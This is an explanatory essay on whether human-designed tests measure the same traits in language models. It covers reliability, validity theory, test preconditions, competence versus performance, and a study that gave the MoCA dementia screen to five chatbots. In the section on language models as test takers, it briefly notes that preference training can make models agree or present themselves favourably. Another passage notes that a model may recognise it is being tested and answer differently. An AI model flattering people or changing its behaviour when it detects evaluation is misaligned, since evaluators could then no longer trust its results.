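# Construct validity of human-comparison tests applied to AI systems

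## What does it take for a test to measure a trait?

Psychological and educational tests are standard sets of questions or tasks that examiners use to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as a person's intelligence, anxiety or knowledge of chemistry. Psychologists and exam boards designed these tests for people, but AI researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people interpret the results as they would a person's, taking a high score on an intelligence test to show intelligence and a stable profile on a personality questionnaire to show a personality. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the trait.

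Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to AI systems to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. The comparison depends on our already knowing that robot arms have no pulse. We don't have the same certainty about whether a language model has intelligence or a personality, and Sühr and colleagues grant that no one can prove that models lack a personality. Researchers can still work out what would have to be true for a model's test score to mean what it means in a person.

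A human-comparison test is a test built for people, or scored against people's results, that is given to an AI system. Exams are the best-known kind. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI listed the model's scores on American entrance exams for universities, graduate schools and law schools alongside the distribution of human scores, and the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 contain similar tables. Researchers have also given models IQ tests, pattern puzzles that require reasoning about unfamiliar material, and personality questionnaires, including some for narcissism and psychopathy. Others have used the short tests doctors use to screen for dementia, or stories that test theory of mind, the ability to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

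### Scores, norms and reliability

An item is a single question or task on a test. A scoring rule turns the answers to all the items into a number called the score. The construct is the trait or ability that the test's makers want the score to reflect, which cannot be observed directly.

A raw score of 31 out of 40 tells a reader very little. It gets its meaning from a norm sample, the group of people whose results the makers collected in advance. IQ is the plainest case, because the scale expresses a person's standing in such a group and nothing more:

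$$IQ = 100 + 15 \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the raw score, $\mu$ is the average raw score of people of the same age in the norm sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread. With an average of 23 and a standard deviation of 4, a raw score of 31 becomes an IQ of 130, which only about two people in a hundred exceed. If a researcher puts a language model's raw score of 31 into the same formula, the result is also 130. This means that the model got as many items right as a person near the top of the sample. The formula provides no evidence for the further claim that the model has whatever trait such a person has.

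The people in the original sample also influence which items a test keeps. Sühr and colleagues describe the process for a personality test. The test makers write items for a target population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and try them out on a sample. They then run a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the groups do not match the theory of the trait, the makers revise the items and try again. The finished test suits that population, but whether it suits any other, even another group of humans, is an open question.

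A score also has to be reliable, which means that it comes out much the same when the trait has not changed. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of testing, splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and a random error $E$, so that $X = T + E$. The true score is the average that a test taker would get over endless repetitions. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

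$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three ways to estimate reliability. Researchers can repeat the test later (test–retest reliability), give an equivalent version with different wording (parallel forms), or check whether items about the same trait agree with each other (internal consistency). A score's correlation with another variable cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so low reliability limits what any later study can find. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most 0.63 with an outcome, even if the trait and the outcome are perfectly correlated. For comparison, the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks.

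A highly reliable test may still fail to measure the trait it is meant to measure. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer, built for body temperatures of roughly 95 to 107°F, that someone dips into boiling water. It shows its maximum every time, so the reading is perfectly repeatable but gives almost no information about how hot the water is. In the equation, $T$ is whatever recurs on each repetition, and that may be a limit of the instrument or a fixed habit of the test taker as easily as the trait.

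### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The prevailing view among measurement specialists is that validity applies to the interpretation of a test's scores, although in ordinary speech people call the test itself valid or invalid. Messick (1995) took this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* because a score depends on the person responding and the setting as well as on the items.

If a fluent reader gets a low mark on arithmetic problems written out in English sentences, that is some evidence of weak arithmetic. The same mark from a child who began learning English last month may reflect little besides the child's English. The same score can therefore support the conclusion "this child is poor at arithmetic" in one case and not in the other. Messick called the second child's problem construct-irrelevant difficulty. He also described construct-irrelevant easiness, which arises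 when some test takers already know the material, such as the passage in a reading comprehension test, and so score higher than their reading skill warrants. A test can also fail by covering too little of the trait, and Messick held that every assessment, to some degree, both leaves out part of the trait and measures things unrelated to it.

### The nomological network

An examiner can sometimes check a test directly against what it is supposed to predict. For example, an employer can compare scores on a dexterity test with output on the assembly line. Tests of anxiety or intelligence cannot be checked this way, because any rating by a psychiatrist or a teacher is itself a fallible sign of the trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate such tests. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs,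 which link it to other constructs and, at some points, to things that people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek for "law".

In their invented example, "test X" might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation could also mean that the test measures academic ambition, so the investigator gathers more evidence. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores fall in the expected order across four diagnostic groups, with patients in an anxiety state scoring highest. Scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition reading.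 If the current theory of anxiety can accommodate all the links that appeared, and predicted none of those that failed to appear, the investigator can be fairly confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

The missing correlations support the test as much as the ones that were found, since a test that correlated with everything would be no better supported. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged a weakness in this method. When a prediction fails, the data cannot show whether the test or the theory is at fault, so the investigator has some freedom in choosing which to revise. But they held that an investigator who keeps getting negative results cannot go on claiming that the test reflects the construct.

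Psychologists have endorsed this programme more than they have followed it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify such a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. This matters for comparisons with AI because some of the questionnaires now given to models lack, even for people, the full evidence of validity that critics demand for models.

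### From a score to a claim

In 2014 three American professional bodies, for education research, psychology and educational measurement, issued a joint edition of their *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It treats validity much as Messick did, as a single argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, give the list with examples from language testing:

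- test content, such as whether the tasks and topics are relevant to the construct;
- response processes, meaning how test takers arrive at their answers, which researchers can study in a reading test by tracking eye movements;
- internal structure, including whether items work alike for different groups of test takers;
- relations to outside variables, for instance the link between scores and later grades;
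- the consequences of using the scores.

Messick's own list had six aspects. The additional one was generalizability, the extent to which an interpretation carries over to other populations, settings and tasks. This aspect is most in doubt when a test designed for people is given to machines.

An examiner cannot tell from a list of evidence how much is enough. The measurement theorist Michael Kane addressed this by asking test users to write out their interpretation as a chain of inferences and look for the weakest one. He requires at least three inferences. In an English listening test, the scoring inference goes from what the applicant did to a number, and depends on fair and accurate marking. The generalization inference goes from that number to how the applicant would score on another day or another version of the test. The extrapolation inference goes from test scores to how well the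 applicant will follow a lecture outside the test. Burstein and LaFlair stress that each inference depends on the ones before it, so biased marking ruins the argument however good the evidence about lectures is.

Chapelle and colleagues applied the approach to TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions, and counted six inferences to Kane's three. One of their additions was explanation, which attributes the performance to the construct. A score can therefore support a forecast about performance elsewhere without supporting any account of what produced the score. This difference becomes important when the test taker is an AI system.

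### Does the trait have to exist?

Everything so far concerns evidence for an interpretation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that this confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test again, and correlations with other traits become secondary. They argue that research should focus on how the attribute affects the answers.

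The definition is appealing when applied to a thermometer, which works because heat expands the mercury. If heat did not, no amount of correlation with other measurements would make the thermometer a valid measure of temperature. But psychologists can seldom say what the corresponding process is for intelligence or extraversion, so although the definition sets a clear standard, they often cannot tell whether a test meets it.

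The same three psychologists had earlier shown how much depends on the word "measure". In *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh examined the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" under different theories of measurement:

- Under the strictest theory, numbers must preserve the observed relations between people. Two people with different patterns of right answers can end up with the same IQ, so the sentence is false.
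- Under classical test theory, someone who equates intelligence with the true score makes the sentence true by definition, and empty. Someone who takes measuring to be mere correlation lets nearly every test measure nearly everything.
- Latent variable theory treats the trait as a hidden quantity behind the answers. The sentence is then true if expected scores rise with intelligence and, among people of equal intelligence, depend systematically on nothing else.

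They concluded that no logical argument or finding forces a choice among these theories, and that until someone chooses one, whether IQ tests "really" measure intelligence is not a purely factual question. The question is just as ambiguous when people ask it about a language model.

### A language model as test taker

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. To test one, researchers submit each item as a text prompt, usually with an instruction such as to reply with a number from 1 to 5. The model generates its reply one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A person or program then extracts the answer from the reply and scores it. Some researchers skip the reply and compare the probabilities of the answer options directly.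 If all the items go into one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the text that the model continues, and Lin warns that consistency between answers may then come from the conversation and not be evidence of a trait. Training also affects the answers. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust it toward the replies that human raters prefer, which can make it inclined to agree with statements or to present itself favourably.

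Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Taken literally, this definition excludes machines, but their general principles do not. They pointed out that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas at room temperature, although the methods for finding the two have nothing in common, because one theory ties both results to the same quantity. Intelligence could in principle be one construct in people and models, but only if a theory tied both sets of test results to it. Some of the evidence for test X, namely the sweating palms and the electric shocks, has no counterpart in a language model. An ability such as arithmetic is easier to test in both, since anyone can check whether people or models with high scores also do well on further sums. Even then, the correlations in a network come from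 comparing many individuals, so a thousand replies from one model can't be treated as a thousand test takers.

According to Messick and the *Standards*, a test's validity must be argued again for a new kind of respondent, and the outcome is open. Messick applied the principles of validity to scores for objects and institutions as well as persons, so this view neither exempts machines nor excludes them. But evidence from human samples does not automatically apply to machines. According to Lin, anyone who wants to use the human trait word must justify it as part of the validation. This includes checking for measurement invariance, which holds when test takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

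The definition that Borsboom and colleagues proposed is the most demanding for an AI system, because it requires the trait to exist before any statistics can count as evidence of validity. A model may reliably endorse the item "I worry about the future". But Lin observes that anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and researchers have not established these in language models. If a model lacks the trait, something else must be causing its scores, even if they correlate as expected. The second condition, that the trait causes the score, may be easier to examine in a model than in a person. Researchers can control what a model learns from, train it further on a chosen task, or change one feature of a question and ask the same model again with no memory of the first attempt. Sühr and colleagues, who want AI-specific tests in place of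 human ones, count this experimental control among the advantages that machine learning has over psychology.

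## What does a human test take for granted about the person taking it?

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that researchers have validated on people. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read. Dogs clearly have some intelligence, so the score doesn't show how much the dog has. The test works on people because its makers could assume that anyone taking it could read.

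A human test has preconditions, which are things that must be true of the test taker before the score can be evidence about the construct. A child's score on a written arithmetic test depends on the child's arithmetic, but also on whether the child can read the questions, understands what they ask for, is paying attention and is trying to answer. Test makers seldom measure these other things, but they try to hold them roughly constant so that differences between scores come mostly from arithmetic. They therefore use standard administration, giving every test taker the same instructions, practice items and time limit, usually in a quiet room. They may also leave people out of the norm sample if a precondition is in doubt.

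The other option is to change the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that giving a deaf person a written version and a blind person a spoken version may be the only way to measure the same ability in both. They propose that a fair change neither adds nor hides information about the task.

### People who cannot take the standard test

Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues (2015), in *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, tested 30 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who spoke little or not at all. Among other tests, they gave the children the parts of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test, that need no spoken answer. No child could complete all of these parts, and only six could complete any.

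The same children also took Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a set of patterns, each with a piece missing. The researchers chose a version in which the child fits a movable piece into a hole in a board and does not need to point, which many of these children could not do. The examiners gave no spoken instructions. If a child stacked the pieces or tried them all in turn, the examiner practised with the child on a jigsaw puzzle until the child was clearly choosing one piece. Sessions lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and some children needed six. Twenty-six of the 30 children finished the patterns. Seventeen scored in the normal range, and eight of those did at least as well as the average child of their age.

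Raven's patterns cover less than the Wechsler test, which also includes vocabulary and memory, so these results can't be converted into Wechsler IQs. They do show that for many of these children, failing the Wechsler test did not mean they couldn't reason about patterns. Courchesne and colleagues also recruited 30 non-autistic children for comparison, then dropped three because of epilepsy, a language disorder and a possible attention disorder. Such exclusions are normal practice, and they mean that the comparison scores came only from children who were likely to meet the usual preconditions.

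After a severe brain injury, doctors check whether a patient is aware by asking for a movement, but a patient may understand the request and be unable to move. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, a study at six medical centres, included 241 patients who made no visible response to spoken commands. When researchers asked them to perform a mental task and recorded their brain activity, 60 of them (25%) showed a response. The recordings showed a response in only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands. The brain test evidently has preconditions of its own, so the 60 may well be an undercount.

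### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A failure shows that the trait is absent only if every precondition held. Suppose a teacher gives 100 children arithmetic problems written in English. Eighty of the children can do arithmetic, but 20 of those 80 fail because they cannot read English. The 20 who cannot do arithmetic also fail. If the teacher concludes that none of the 40 children who failed can do arithmetic, the teacher will be wrong about half of them.

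Small risks also add up. Suppose that a test has five preconditions, each of which holds for 90% of test takers, independently of the others. The share of people with the trait who meet all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so about four in ten of them fail, although no single precondition looked like much of a problem.

A pass shows that the trait is present only if the test taker had no other way to get the right answers. Take the first 100 children again, and suppose that all of them can read but that the answers have leaked to half of the 20 who cannot do arithmetic. Ninety children pass, and ten of them, or 11%, lack the skill. In another school, only 20 children in 100 can do arithmetic, and the answers have leaked to half of the other 80. Sixty children pass there, and 40 of them, or 67%, lack the skill, even though the leak reached the same fraction of weak students. Nobody knows beforehand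 how common the trait is in a new kind of test taker, so it is hard to say how much an alternative route weakens a pass as evidence.

There is more than one way to get a good IQ score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo cite a very small computer program from 2003, which scored relatively well on many IQ tests, as a reason to doubt what such a score means for any machine.

### The animal that ignores the mark

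The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the mirror test to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves. An experimenter puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or scrapes the mark only when the mirror is there. Most species fail, and many researchers have concluded that they lack self-awareness.

To pass the mirror test, an animal must recognise itself, but it must also look at its reflection, rely on vision and care about a spot on its skin. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, collect cases where one of these last three conditions was probably missing. Gorillas generally avoid gazing at each other's faces, and nearly all of them failed. The exception was Koko, who was raised by people and did not have this habit. Dogs show little interest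 in mirrors but pass what may be a version of the test based on smell. Even in great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30% to 40% of individuals pass, and it would be odd to conclude that only those individuals are self-aware. People can fail too. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed or paid any attention to the mark, perhaps because they had seen few mirrors.

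*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of the motivation explanation. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, so a brown spot that looks like a parasite should matter to them. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat. All 14 fish scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Six of the fish also received blue and green marks, which look nothing like a parasite, and none scraped those. An experimenter who had used only blue or green marks would have recorded that the species fails the mirror test.

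The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations for a pass. An itch should have made the fish scrape even without a mirror, but they did so only when the mark was deeper in the flesh. To test whether the sight of any marked throat was enough, the researchers showed six fish a marked neighbour behind glass, and none reacted. However, five of nine fish that had never seen a mirror scraped within two hours, although less often than experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to treat this as evidence against self-recognition.

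A pass also doesn't show what the animal recognised. It might only have noticed that the image moves when it does, which requires no mental picture of itself. In a later experiment, the fish saw still photographs, so they couldn't rely on matching movement. They attacked pictures of strangers but not of themselves, and scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark on their own picture but not on a stranger's. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own face, a stronger inference than the mirror test alone would support.

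### Attention, language and cooperation in a language model

A person's attention is limited and lapses. When an examiner reads out a string of digits, someone distracted at the third digit cannot go back for it. A language model gets the digits as text, which stays in its input while it writes the answer. Engineers use "attention" for the calculation that weighs the earlier tokens at each step, but the word does not refer to alertness or effort in that sense. A model can still overlook a detail in a very long input, and it cannot use text beyond the maximum length it accepts.

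A wrong assumption about the test taker can make a pass misleading as well as a failure unfair. Examiners use repeating digits backwards as a memory test because it is hard for people, who have to hold the digits in memory. A model with the digits in its input is closer to a person reading them off a card. The test relies on the test taker being unable to look back at the digits, so a perfect score from the model is poor evidence of a good memory.

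A human test assumes that the person taking it understands the language of the instructions and items. Test makers use plain wording, translations and practice questions to ensure this. Current models read English fluently, but small changes in how a question is presented can still alter their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, the way text is split into tokens and restrictions on the reply among the factors that affect performance. Its example is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer a question about a character's false belief in the format the test requires, but may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the other possible endings.

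Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception and argue that the miscounting supports no strong conclusion about the model's reasoning. Similarly, if a person gets a sum wrong because they misread a blurred number, the error isn't evidence of weak arithmetic.

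An examiner assumes that a person will cooperate by trying to do well on an ability test or answering a questionnaire truthfully. This assumption is harder to apply to a language model. People cooperate for reasons such as pride, getting a job or getting help from a doctor, and examiners know when those reasons fail. A language model answers because its developers trained it to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. It will usually complete even a long and tedious test, but trained compliance is different from a wish to describe oneself accurately. A compliant model may rate the statement "I sleep well" from 1 to 5 even though it does not sleep. The examiner relies on people who agreed to a questionnaire to object to items that make no sense for them, as they normally would. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which could change its answers.

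### Preconditions that are easy to overlook

Many tests assume that the person taking them has a body. Questionnaires about anxiety and depression include questions about appetite, tiredness or a pounding heart, and a model's answers cannot be reports of these. Other tests assume that the person has had a chance to learn where they are and what day it is. Doctors screening for dementia commonly ask for today's date and the name of the town. A model with no clock and no access to its surroundings may get both wrong without having forgotten anything.

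Ability tests also assume that the test taker has not seen the items before. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor may have reused questions and the student memorised the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, raises the same possibility on a larger scale. It is unclear how new a question has to be. Changing the characters' names in a well-known story is probably not enough, but changing the plot might be. Human test takers, too, always have some relevant experience before they start.

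Perhaps the least visible assumption is that someone who has the tested skill also has related skills that the test leaves out. A law exam covers a small part of what lawyers do. It is still useful, because a person who can analyse a difficult contract on paper can almost certainly also do things the exam doesn't test, such as read an email, notice that a client is upset and remember what the client said in the morning. Human abilities tend to occur together, so a test can indicate many abilities it doesn't measure. This has often not been true of machines. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone mentioned systems that solved university-level mathematics problems but could fail to add up seven ones. Today's models are far better at arithmetic, but the example shows why an examiner cannot assume that correlations found in people also hold for machines. The step from a test score to performance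 outside the test, which Kane called the extrapolation inference, depends heavily on those correlations.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a system is able to do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who loses track of a long sentence may know the grammar but have run out of working memory. *Neurobiology of cognitive abilities in early childhood autism* applies this distinction to tests for toddlers, which record what a child does and leave the examiner to infer competence.

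Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compared people with machines had neglected a lesson that child psychologists had learned long before. Babies who drop their toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, and the babies looked longer at an object that floated in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. Longer looking is arguably weaker evidence than Firestone suggests, since a floating object is also unfamiliar, but the test does remove the demand for skilled hands.

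Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side fails because of a constraint that the other does not face, and took examples from image-recognition programs of the time:

- Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, could make a program label it a dog. Elsayed and colleagues made the program view the image through a simulated retina. The changes now had to be larger, and people who saw the altered images briefly also tended to say "dog".
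- They can give people the machine's limitation. Programs had labelled patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which seemed bizarre. But the programs had to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- They can fit the task to each side. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Programs declined gradually on the same patches, which experimenters had selected using people. On patches selected using the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

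In all these cases, an apparent difference between human and machine vision depended at least partly on how researchers had tested the two. Firestone was writing about image classifiers, and the results are weak evidence about present language models, but the method also applies to them.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have applied the distinction to language models. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. The first is to assume that whenever a model fails, it must lack the competence. They name three other possible causes of failure. A task may make demands unrelated to the tested skill, such as an awkward answer format. The model may have too little room for computation, for instance if it must answer in one word with no intermediate working. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another that would have produced the right answer.

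A riddle about a surgeon shows how tempting it is to treat a wrong answer as proof that an ability is missing. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". Language models gave the expected answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, some still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died, and some users concluded that the models could not reason. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They have matched the question too quickly to a familiar one, but nobody infers that they cannot read or reason. Still, such an error is stronger evidence of poor reasoning if it appears across many unrelated questions than if it depends on one famous riddle.

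The second mistake is to dismiss a model's success because it reached the answer in a way that people do not. This seems to conflict with the rule that a pass counts only if no other route was open, but the rule need only exclude methods that fail on other problems the ability should cover. Someone with an abacus multiplies differently from someone with a pencil, but both can multiply new numbers, while a student who has memorised the answers cannot. An unfamiliar method is therefore a reason to test the model on other problems that call for the same ability. If the method fails on them, the original pass does not show that the model has the ability.

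This works well for abilities that people define by results, but less well for traits like anxiety, because how the state feels or what it does to the body may be part of what the word means. Grzankowski and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. A test score can't settle whether that discomfort is part of having a belief, in which case a system without it has no beliefs, or just a fact about human beings, in which case its absence is irrelevant.

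### Can preconditions excuse any failure?

A critic may reply that, by this reasoning, no wrong answer could ever count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Its defenders could always blame the wording, the tokens, the answer format or something else, and their claim that the model is competent would then have no content.

The objection is right about excuses that nobody tests, but an excuse of this kind can be tested, because it implies that the test taker will pass once the missing precondition is supplied. Sometimes the test taker still fails. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, and one explanation was that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the language's grammar. Firestone argues that after this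 result it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Marmosets failed the mirror test even when marked with chocolate cream, a food they love, and they tried to eat it off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues, who blame many failures on marks that mean nothing to the animal, concede that this probably indicates a lack of self-recognition.

Firestone cites experiments by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Low visual acuity could not explain the failure, and neither could the labels, since people and networks chose between the same two. Few explanations remained except that the networks lacked the ability, though Firestone acknowledged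 that a more accommodating test might still have revealed it.

Supplying a precondition may give away the answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo proposed adding no information about the task, but that rule is easy to break with a language model. A researcher who rewrites a question until the model gets it right may have put a hint into the wording, and one who tries fifty versions and reports the best has given the model fifty chances. It is safer to decide on the change beforehand and try it on test takers known to lack the ability. If they start passing, the change has added a way to pass without it.

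Sometimes it is better to replace the test. *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* proposes a task in which an animal has to recognise that its own body is in the way. The animal does not need to recognise an image or care about a mark. But an animal might understand where its body is without recognising its face, so passing this task would not overturn a failure on the mirror test.

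Until someone runs such a check, an excuse leaves the question open. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary go further and suggest that many failures in the mirror test are false negatives, and that the early common ancestors of vertebrates were already self-aware. As far as they know, cleaner wrasse are the only species that researchers have tested with a mark that matters in the animal's normal life, though marmosets are a partial exception. The use of meaningless marks on other species is a good reason to stop counting their failures as evidence that they lack self-awareness, but it is not evidence that they have it.

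## How does detecting a trait differ from measuring it?

A home pregnancy test detects a hormone in the urine and shows one of two results. A darker line does not reliably show that a pregnancy is further along, partly because the hormone peaks at around ten weeks and then falls. To find out how far along a pregnancy is, a doctor measures the fetus on an ultrasound scan.

Detecting a trait or condition means deciding whether it is present. Measuring a trait means placing a test taker on a scale where differences in score reflect differences in the trait. Both can produce a number, so they are easy to confuse. For example, a dementia screen gives a score out of 30, but doctors mainly use it to decide who needs a fuller examination.

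### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

To find out how well a detector works, researchers need reference cases, which are people whose true status they know from a better source, such as a scan a few weeks after a pregnancy test. They then calculate the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Neither rate means much without the other, because a test that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity but is useless.

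The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a ten-minute test for mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability beyond normal ageing but not severe enough to count as dementia. In the 2005 study that introduced it, Nasreddine and colleagues gave the test to 94 patients with a clinical diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and 90 healthy older people. With scores below 26 out of 30 counted as positive, the test had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.87.

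A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who have the condition. Suppose a doctor tests 1,000 people, of whom 200 (20%) are impaired. The test flags 180 of the 200, along with 104 of the 800 healthy people, so a positive result is right 180 times out of 284, or about 63% of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 (2%) are impaired, the test flags 18 of them and about 127 of the other 980. A positive result is then right only about 12% of the time. In general,

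$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

where $Se$ is the sensitivity, $Sp$ the specificity and $p$ the base rate.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with the people tested. Healthy people with less schooling tend to score lower on the MoCA, so its standard instructions add a point for anyone with 12 years of education or less. Lowering the cut-off also changes both measures, because the test then flags fewer healthy people but misses more impaired ones. In a 2018 review of later studies, Carson, Leach and Murphy concluded that a cut-off of 23 is more accurate overall than the original 26.

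### What a measure has to do

A measure has to track the trait across a range, so people with more of the trait should tend to score higher, near the top and bottom of the range as well as in the middle. A detector only needs to work near its cut-off.

The healthy people in the 2005 study averaged about 27 out of 30 on the MoCA. Its tasks include naming three animals and counting down from 100 by sevens, which most healthy adults can do. A brilliant physicist and an average bus driver may both score 29, so their scores wouldn't show any difference in ability. This doesn't matter to a doctor looking for impairment, but it would make the MoCA a poor choice for ranking healthy people by intelligence.

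Anyone can turn a measure into a detector by adding a cut-off, but the distinction still matters because the measure's accuracy doesn't show that the detector works. For example, someone could measure people's heights accurately with a tape and declare that everyone over 190 cm is a basketball player. Most tall people don't play basketball, and a more precise tape would not help. To show that the cut-off detects basketball players, its user would have to try it on people known to play and people known not to.

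Detecting a trait and measuring it differ in what researchers have validated, and one test can have some evidence for both uses. In the 2005 study, average MoCA scores were about 27 in healthy people, 22 in those with mild cognitive impairment and 16 in those with mild Alzheimer's disease, so among such people lower scores tend to go with worse conditions. All of that evidence comes from human patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

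### Five chatbots take a dementia screen

Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave the MoCA to five chatbots for *Age against the machine*, published in the Christmas issue of *The BMJ*. The chatbots received the same instructions as human patients, and two neurologists evaluated the answers using the official scoring guidelines. The researchers treated a score below 26 as a sign of mild cognitive impairment.

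| Part of the test (maximum) | ChatGPT 4o | ChatGPT 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing and visual planning (5) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Naming animals (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Language (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed recall of five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Orientation in time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
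| **Total (30)** | **26** | **25** | **25** | **22** | **16** |

Only ChatGPT 4o reached 26. Dayan and colleagues concluded that almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse.

Several of the tasks differed from the human versions, although the instructions were the same. In one attention task, a doctor reads out letters and the patient taps a hand at every "A". The chatbots received the letters in writing and marked each "A" with an asterisk or printed the word "tap". As with digits given as text, the chatbots received the whole list at once, so there is little reason to think the written version tests sustained attention.

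Patients draw a clock with pencil and paper, but some chatbots had to draw theirs with text characters (ASCII art), which Dayan and colleagues compared to handing a patient a pencil. Gemini 1.5 drew an avocado-shaped clock this way, and they noted that researchers have linked small, avocado-shaped clocks to dementia. That link is based on people's drawings. Text characters are usually taller than they are wide, so a circle with equal numbers of rows and columns will look stretched whether a person or a chatbot types it. In another task, which asks people to join numbers and letters in alternating order, Claude described the right path in words but could not draw it, and got no point.

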